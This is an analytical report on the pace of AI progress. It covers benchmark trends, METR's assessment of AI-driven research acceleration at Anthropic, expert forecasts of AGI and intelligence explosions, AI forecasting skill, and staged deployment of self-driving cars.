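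Harder tasks would solve only part of the problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that every task can be scored automatically, that no task involves working with other agents, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. He also criticizes METR for timing a small and unrepresentative group of people. These faults would not distort the trend if they made every horizon too long by the same factor. But companies train their models on tasks with automatic checks, so performance on such tasks may be improving faster than performance on ordinary work. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

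### A leap on one benchmark

People can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, according to the foundation's *Claude Opus 5*, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same three models scored 155, 162 and 166. The 7-point difference on the index between the two Claude models, which were released five and a half months apart, is close to what the trend of 14 points a year predicts.

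The formula behind the index shows how both can be true. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 0.5% on it. A model 11 points stronger, such as GPT-6 Astra, should score about 55%. Steady progress is enough to produce a leap on any steep benchmark once models approach its difficulty. Benchmark designers look for tasks that current models fail, so most new benchmarks start on the flat lower part of the curve. Anyone who picks the fastest-rising of several dozen benchmarks will therefore find a leap in almost any year.

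The harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 99.9% used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, the text available to a model as it works. The harness added 37 points without any change to the model, more than GPT-6 Astra's 33-point lead over Claude Opus 5. A company that has tested a model for months could see a similar jump after updating only the software around it, and its earlier evidence might no longer apply.

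### One exponential or two S-curves?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's data fit a coming plateau as well as they fit exponential growth. In their model, a time horizon h is the product of two technologies:

h = γ1 × b × (1 + γ2 × r)

Here b is the quality of the base model and r the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models that don't reason. Each follows an S-curve over time, and γ1 and γ2 are constants. When b levels off, r is still rising quickly, so their product can look exponential for years. Once r levels off too, growth ends unless someone invents a third technology.

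Ge and colleagues fitted the model to 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They put the inflection point, where an S-curve stops getting steeper, at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. They also fitted a single S-curve to the horizons, and its inflection point was in June 2025.

The single S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures overstate the single curve's advantage. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, so the few longest horizons determine almost all of the result, whereas METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, which gives the early models equal weight. The single curve also did best partly because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimize this error. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and call their model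 an alternative, not a rebuttal.

Later models have ruled out the single S-curve. A quantity that follows an S-curve can at most double after the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after the supposed inflection with a time horizon of about three hours, so the ceiling should have been below six hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was at least twice that ceiling, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was almost three times as high as the ceiling.

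The two-curve model is harder to test because it stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. After June 2026, r can at most double and b, already past its inflection, can grow by less than that, so the horizon can increase less than fourfold. Both forecasts were too low by spring 2026. Doubling GPT-5's three-hour horizon every seven months gives about six hours in March 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours.

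The forecasts differ most from July onwards, when METR's tasks could no longer measure the best models. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best substitute, and it showed no slowdown up to September. That is only three months of data, but so far it is evidence against a plateau in 2026.

The idea behind the model may be right even if its dates are wrong, since reasoning did produce a second wave of progress. *METR Time Horizons* also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, for a related reason. Companies could increase reinforcement learning very quickly while it used little of their computing power, but they cannot once it uses a large share. The weakness of such models is that their proponents can explain continued growth after the fact by adding another S-curve. Ge and colleagues concede that their forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning occurs. AI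 that speeds up AI research might be such a breakthrough.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both series depend on models that companies release or let outsiders test. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also opened its internal records to METR's researchers from 12 August to 29 October. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of any acceleration came from AI. They published their conclusions on 5 November.

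In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's summary of the information it saw, which included test scores of unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

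METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as it had between October 2023 and October 2025. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true factor was 1.3 or 3.

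Under other reasonable ways of analyzing the data, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. It is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. From Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose by 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. If the comparison ends with Claude Opus 5 in July, the ratio falls to 1.4. Progress in Anthropic's public models has therefore probably accelerated too, but the size of the increase depends on which model ends the comparison.

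The record across all companies meanwhile kept rising at about 14 points a year. In September 2025, Anthropic's best model was three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 it held the record. Some of Anthropic's acceleration was therefore catching up, which may partly explain why METR's estimate is lower for all developers together. Revenue totals, by contrast, can overstate acceleration. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share increased.

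### How much of it did AI cause?

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, so outsiders cannot check it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long.

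If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times as fast as before, and AI would raise that pace by a factor of about 1.7. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model felt about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

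METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on the company's Slack, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an earlier example in which engineers become 1.6 times as fast but AI progress speeds up by only 15% to 20%, because engineering is one of several inputs.

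METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop further progress within twelve months. It has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information came in. METR also says it may have overstated the acceleration, since benchmarks may exaggerate improvement on messier work, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

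The redactions make it difficult to weigh these points. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, and it takes no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it access to models. The assessment is therefore more credible than a company's own claim, but readers have to rely on METR's judgment because they can't examine the removed evidence.

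Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up research. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have helped other companies go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

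### The factor of two

The difference between a factor of 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two years of progress in one year. By the time its AI speeds up research that much, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development more closely.

In August 2026, Anthropic stated publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document was less certain, with a central estimate just below two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible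 that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR had raised a similar problem in May. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also criticized the company for overlooking that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it. When the plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, an estimate given to one decimal place cannot settle whether a company has crossed such a threshold. To have its precautions in place on time, a company has to act while its best estimate is still clearly below the threshold.

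### Research tasks inside the companies

Anthropic used its own models to estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August. This figure appears to conflict with METR's finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions. Both can be right if Claude leads many routine tasks while people make the most important decisions. Anthropic reports that Claude can match skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but remains much worse at choosing which goals to pursue.

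Scores have recently improved on another of the company's tests, which measures how well a model could substitute for its researchers. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 54.8% and the later Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, so a newer model is not always better at research.

Code output is harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa of METR, speaking only for himself, points out that if coding had been half of the work and the rest had been a strict bottleneck, Anthropic could not have reached its eightfold rise in code. Either its engineers now use large amounts of code in place of other work, or much of the extra code is less useful. Kwa's colleagues disagree about his assumptions.

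OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI staff gave to AI needed human intervention. METR counts a task only if the model completes it alone, so OpenAI's successes are not directly comparable with METR's.

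In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam sees OpenAI's data as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate both how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. He finds a similar gap in data from Google. In his view, benchmark designers favor tasks with clear right answers, while real research is messy.

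Naam's data come from actual work, which makes them valuable, but they cover only four months. Staff may hand over harder tasks as systems improve, which would hold down the measured success rate. He uses little data from Anthropic because the company has not released enough detail. His finding and METR's are compatible, since METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. If both are right, the easily tested part of research is accelerating while the rest improves more slowly, and the overall effect depends on how much of the work remains messy.

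### Models the public has not seen

When METR finished its assessment, Anthropic had three internal models better than any public one. It had finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and adding the unreleased models raised the estimate to METR's 1.9. thezvi argues that someone looking only at public models could still have seen a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace.

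Faster progress also means larger jumps in capability between public releases. At Anthropic's earlier pace of about 13 points a year, a four-month delay hides about four points of progress, and at 1.9 times that pace it hides about eight. If Anthropic then released only its latest model, outsiders would have no experience with the versions in between.

Public scores therefore lag behind what companies can do, and the lag may vary by company. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it cannot show whether OpenAI or Google also has a widening gap between its internal and public models. Companies could report the index scores of their unreleased models without explaining how they built them. Outsiders could then estimate how large the next step is likely to be before they have to decide what to let the new model do.

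## Forecasts: what experts expected and what happened

People outside AI companies cannot test unreleased models, so they often rely on expert forecasts. Most forecasters give a date by which AI will reach some level of ability. A few surveys have also covered how suddenly AI will improve after that.

### What researchers expect after human-level AI

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It asks about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered. Each question about suddenness went to about 300 of them.

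AI Impacts asked the researchers how likely the feedback argument was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median answer was "about even", meaning 41% to 60%.

Researchers gave more cautious answers when AI Impacts asked about the outcome itself. The median researcher put the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, at 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 80% within thirty years. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the median estimates were 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

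Researchers' opinions about how abruptly AI would improve after reaching human level have hardly changed. The two-year medians were the same in 2016 and 2022, and an older poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), also found a median probability of 10% for superintelligence within two years of human-level AI. The median date for HLMI, however, moved from 2061 to 2047 over the same surveys.

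The 20% covers only the two years after HLMI, however, so it is not the researchers' probability of an abrupt takeoff. HLMI includes physical work, which means AI could take over AI research years before it can do every task. Someone who expects the explosion in those years might give a low probability for the two years after HLMI, because most of the acceleration would already have happened.

AI Impacts ran its newest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analyzed 1,580 of them. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had moved to 2042. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because their employers publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to find participants.

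The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This is reassuring about the mix of respondents, but it doesn't show whether nonrespondents held different opinions.

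Interviews can reach people the surveys miss. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at universities were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at AI companies. If the same difference exists among researchers in general, AI Impacts' medians would be higher with more company staff in the sample. Company staff know more about unreleased models, but their careers and the value of their shares depend on rapid progress.

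In a more recent poll, researchers disagreed even about what AI can already do. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers when AI would be able to improve itself recursively with little human help. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 26% said it already could, 21% expected it within two years, and 35% thought it would take three to 25 years. About half also thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, which would allow for the kind of jump Yudkowsky expects. The sample is too small to put much weight on the exact percentages.

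### Different events, different dates

People often compare forecasts from three other groups as if they concerned the same event. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). It also questions superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Metaculus is a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to take part. The AI Futures Project is a small nonprofit whose director, Daniel Kokotajlo, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research within about two years.

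The table compares AI Impacts' newest survey with FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), Metaculus' question list (July 2026), and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026).

| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
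| FRI's superforecasters | Same as above | It arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts' survey | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | Science continues undisrupted | 2042 |
| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a long Turing test, exams and a programming test, and assembles a model car | None | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a set of easier tests, including a video game | None | August 2028 |
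| Lifland, AI Futures Project | AI can replace all the programmers at a leading AI company | None | Mid-2030 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Same as above | None | Mid-2028 |

FRI's median date for AGI, 2050, applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and the median date without the condition would be later than 2050. This is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate questions.

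Much of the spread in the forecasts comes from differences in the events they predict. Programming is one occupation, and most of its results are easy to check. FRI's definition of AGI also covers judges, therapists and managers, and requires AI to outperform most of the good ones. A forecaster could therefore expect automated programmers in 2028 and AGI in FRI's sense in the 2040s without contradiction. A system could also pass all of Metaculus' tests and still be a mediocre lawyer.

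Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training who work in the same organization and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree about how much real-world impact follows from better test scores.

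Small differences in wording can also change what a forecast means. FRI asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030, and first reported that experts gave the rapid one a 23% chance. It corrected the wording after criticism from readers. *Introducing LEAP* explains that the average expert expected 23% of the panelists to say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the closest match. An expert who was certain that exactly 23% would choose it would give it no chance of winning a majority.

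### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on difficult tests. In 2021, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results for June 2022. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH, a set of competition math problems, but it scored 50.3%. On the MMLU exam, they predicted 57% and the actual result was 67.5%. However, they slightly overestimated how well image classifiers would resist deliberately altered pictures.

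In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that level in July 2025. The specialists' forecast was closer, but both groups had thought the result very unlikely.

*AI 2027* provides the most detailed record of overestimates. It predicted that AI agents would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, when the best published scores were about 75%. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of predicted progress takes about eighteen months. They judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on schedule, but because they were grading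 their own work, that judgment is less reliable than the numerical result.

Their dates have moved in both directions. The scenario has superhuman programmers arriving in March 2027. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated programming was late 2029, and by April 2026 it was mid-2028. After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, he wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes this and a skeptic's complaint that METR's redacted report leaves out too much to support such conclusions. Most people who worry about extreme risks from AI still think those risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

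thezvi considers METR's finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. That is hard to square with 65% of the predicted pace unless progress sped up a great deal during 2026, or unless the two comparisons measure different things. Both are probably true. Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded benchmark scores and other public figures for 2025, whereas METR studied one company's internal models almost a year later.

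Other specialists had expected much less. thezvi notes that METR's team did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. It is too early to call Greenblatt's forecast wrong, because METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3.

Forecasts of AI's effects on work have tended to be too early. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. He was closer to the truth about the software, which did become good at reading certain kinds of scan, than about the profession. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology.

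Forecasters therefore tend to underestimate test scores and to expect those scores to change people's work sooner than they do. There are exceptions, and the famous failures are not a random sample of forecasts. A survey that asked people to predict AI's progress during 2025 offers a more systematic check. Epoch AI found that those who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Skill at predicting next year's scores therefore gives little guidance on whose long-run forecast to believe.

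The way forecasters revise their dates suggests that they react too slowly to new results. If they used all the available information, they would be as likely to move their dates later as earlier. But AI Impacts' median date for HLMI has moved earlier with each new survey, by two years between 2016 and 2022, another twelve by 2023 and another five by the end of 2024. Sarma and colleagues find that forecasts made with other methods have also moved earlier, including on Metaculus, where the expected wait for AGI fell from 50 years to about five. This does not prove that today's dates are still too late, because nobody can score a forecast of HLMI until HLMI exists or the forecast date has passed.

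Forecasts of sudden gains are even harder to check. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) describes a paper by 22 researchers who estimate that, if nothing slowed the feedback, AI progress could become ten times as fast in about a year and a half. A year's worth of research would take about five weeks. AI Impacts used the same tenfold threshold for technology in general. Slower progress would not refute the estimate, because it might be due to one of the obstacles the researchers list, such as scarce computing power or training runs of three months or more.

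### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves, and researchers can score them much sooner than they can score predictions about AGI. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates and a 30% chance that a minister will resign. The bank cuts rates and the minister stays. The squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and the score is their average, 0.065. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster who said 95% and 70% would also score about 0.25, despite the better forecast about the bank, because the squared error for the minister would be 0.49.

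FRI runs ForecastBench, which asks language models and people about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have learned the answers in training. When it started in 2024, the general public did about as well as the best model, and superforecasters did clearly better. By an October 2025 update, the best models had overtaken the public. The update adjusted scores for question difficulty, and lower scores are better. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 0.131, GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081.

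The score had thus fallen by about 0.016 a year, and FRI projected that models would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. An interval this wide is typical when the remaining gap is small, because a slight change in the trend's slope moves the crossing date by many months.

Progress looks more dramatic in competition results. In the Metaculus Cup, hundreds of people and some AI systems forecast the same few dozen current events over several months. A system built by the British company Mantic finished eighth in the summer of 2025, and by September 2026 an AI system had won one of the seasonal Cups.

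Winning is a threshold, like the all-or-nothing scores on arithmetic tests. The strongest entrants have similar scores, so a small improvement can move a system past several of them at once. Chance also matters. The average Brier scores of GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters differ by 0.02. If the difference between two forecasters with that gap varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weaker one would still come out ahead over 60 questions about one time in sixteen. With several strong AI systems in each Cup, one of them could win before AI was reliably better than the best people.

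This evidence suggests that AI's forecasting ability improved gradually. Models got better by a similar amount each year, passed the public and then approached the superforecasters, and the first Cup victory came around when FRI's trend made one plausible. Following only the Cups would have given much less warning than following the scores. But most of these questions resolve within months and resemble many earlier ones, whereas an intelligence explosion would have no precedent to give people or AI a base rate.

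## Self-driving vehicles: autonomy levels and the road record

Self-driving vehicles have the longest record of staged deployment. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. The project became Waymo, which now carries passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Other developers took different steps in a different order, and two of them, Uber and Cruise, had to scale back after serious collisions with pedestrians.

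### The six levels of driving automation

Engineers and regulators usually describe self-driving vehicles by six levels of automation, which SAE International, an association of engineers, first published in 2014 as standard J3016. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, distinguishes Levels 0 to 4 by how a person and the system divide the work of driving. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in where the system can drive. Researchers have proposed similar levels for AI agents.

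| Level | Who steers and brakes? | Who watches the road? | Who takes over when something fails? | Where does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Anywhere |
| 1 | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system alerts them | Limited domain |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited domain |
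| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could drive |

Automatic emergency braking does not raise a car's automation level, because it intervenes only for a moment. A car with no other automation is at Level 0.

The driver's duties change most between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. According to Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions*, anyone who has to pay attention is still driving. At Level 3, the person may look away but must respond when the car signals them to take over. They must also notice obvious mechanical faults, such as a broken suspension, without an alert. A Level 4 car has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and switching on its hazard lights, so its passengers can sleep.

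The operating domain is the set of conditions in which a system may drive, including types of road, speeds, weather, light and geographical areas. A system's autonomy level means little without its operating domain. Airport shuttles that follow a fixed, fenced-off course have been at Level 4 for decades. SAE International notes that a Level 3 car for open roads and bad weather would need much more advanced technology than these shuttles.

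A level describes what a system is designed to do, not how reliably it does it. Manufacturers assign the level based on their design intent because no set of tests could determine it. A car designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 on its first test drive, even if an engineer has to grab the wheel every few minutes. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still, by definition, responsible for taking over. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in automated vehicle safety, wrote the *SAE J3016 User Guide* (2021) because people often misunderstand the standard.

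The latest edition of the standard dates from April 2021. DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* lists a successor, on which work began in August 2023.

### Companies did not climb the levels in order

SAE International says that the numbering of the levels implies no ranking by merit or sophistication and no "order of deployment", but many people have read it as a plan. Technology and Society objects that a scheme that points in one direction, with no assessment of whether the destination is desirable, makes a poor roadmap for innovation.

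Level 4 reached the public before Level 3. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* dates Waymo's driverless taxi service to 2020 and the first Level 3 car, a Honda, to 2021. Level 2 systems are now common. According to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist.

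A developer can limit the risk from an immature self-driving system by keeping a human supervisor or by restricting where and when the system operates. Tesla kept the supervisor and let its system drive almost anywhere, while Waymo removed the supervisor but started in one small area. Mercedes-Benz let its system drive only in limited conditions, with a driver ready to take over.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can follow a route through city streets, change lanes and stop at lights. Despite its name, it is a Level 2 system because the driver has to supervise it. Other manufacturers will soon be able to offer more of these abilities in countries that follow United Nations vehicle rules. Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026) reports that rules agreed in January 2026 let Level 2 systems change lanes or overtake without the driver's approval,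 and let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The driver remains responsible for any resulting crash.

Crash rates from supervised driving are hard to interpret because they reflect both the system and its driver. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver corrects 99% of them. Together they crash once every million miles, but the system alone would crash a hundred times as often. The driver may also catch a smaller share of mistakes as the system improves and the driver's attention fades. Vezess cites IIHS data that show no clear evidence that Level 2 systems reduce crashes, although automatic emergency braking does.

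Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee supervising from the passenger seat of each car, and in January 2026 it started offering some rides there without one. In California, where it then held only a permit for testing with a driver, its ride service still used human drivers.

Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot shows how narrow a Level 3 system's domain can be. In the United States, it worked only on approved freeways, in clear weather and at up to 40 miles per hour, which in practice meant traffic jams. The driver could watch a film but had to take over within ten seconds of an alert. If the driver did nothing, the car stopped in its lane with its hazard lights on. The system went on sale in Germany in 2022, and Nevada and California approved it in 2023. In January 2026 the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that Mercedes-Benz was leaving it out of the revised S-Class because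 of high costs and weak demand. The company shifted its focus to more capable Level 2 systems, which work on many more roads but require the driver to watch the road at all times.

### Why Google gave up on handover

Google also began with a system that needed a human ready to take over. Around 2012 it lent employees cars that could drive themselves on highways, on condition that they watched the road. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras inside the cars had recorded people putting on makeup, using their phones and sleeping at about 55 miles per hour.

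He explained that people who have stopped watching the traffic lack the context they need to take over quickly. The problem grows as the system improves, because drivers who have not had to intervene for weeks see less reason to pay attention. Google therefore decided to build a car that would never need its passenger's help, and in 2014 it presented a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals.

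This made the first step much harder. A Level 2 system can go on sale while it still makes frequent mistakes, but a driverless taxi must be able to handle every ordinary failure before its first trip. Waymo made the problem easier by choosing the suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide streets and dry weather. It used human supervisors during development, but they were trained employees in test cars, and passengers never had to supervise.

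A Waymo car can still request information from a remote employee in an unusual situation, such as a blocked road. Waymo says that this assistance helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found that its program followed industry best practice. But a Level 4 car must be able to stop safely even if nobody answers.

### Permits, cities and passengers

California regulates the move from supervised to driverless operation through a series of permits. A company first needs a permit to test with a driver, a trained employee who sits at the wheel and can take control at any time. A driverless testing permit lets the company remove that employee, as long as it keeps a communication link to the car and gives police and firefighters instructions for dealing with it. A deployment permit lets the company offer its vehicles to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles issues all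 three. A taxi company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has separate permits for pilot programs without fares and for paid service.

These stages rely largely on companies' certifications of their own vehicles, and none sets a maximum crash rate. In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would require at least 50,000 miles of testing at each stage for ordinary cars. At the rate in the IIHS study described below, human drivers would average about 0.2 police-reported crashes over that distance. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash would therefore not distinguish a safe system from one that crashed several times as often as people.

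Waymo widened its service gradually. According to IIHS, it opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It began limited operation in Austin in 2024. In San Francisco, employees rode first, then invited members of the public, and from June 2024 anyone could ride. Waymo tested freeway trips with its employees for almost two years before offering them to the public in three areas in November 2025.

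Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first and then rapidly. In its first million driverless miles, the company's cars had two collisions of the kind people would typically report to the police (Waymo, 2023). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), the cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a driver by the end of March 2026. Three months later the total was 271.3 million, and the cars now cover about as many miles in a quarter as they did in the four years from 2021 to 2024.

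### Can a company go back a stage?

Staged deployment protects people only if somebody can reverse a step that turns out badly. Uber's fatal collision tested this at the earliest stage, when a human was still supposed to be monitoring the car. In December 2016, Uber had put self-driving test cars on San Francisco streets without a permit. California revoked the cars' registrations, and Uber moved them to Arizona, which did not require a permit.

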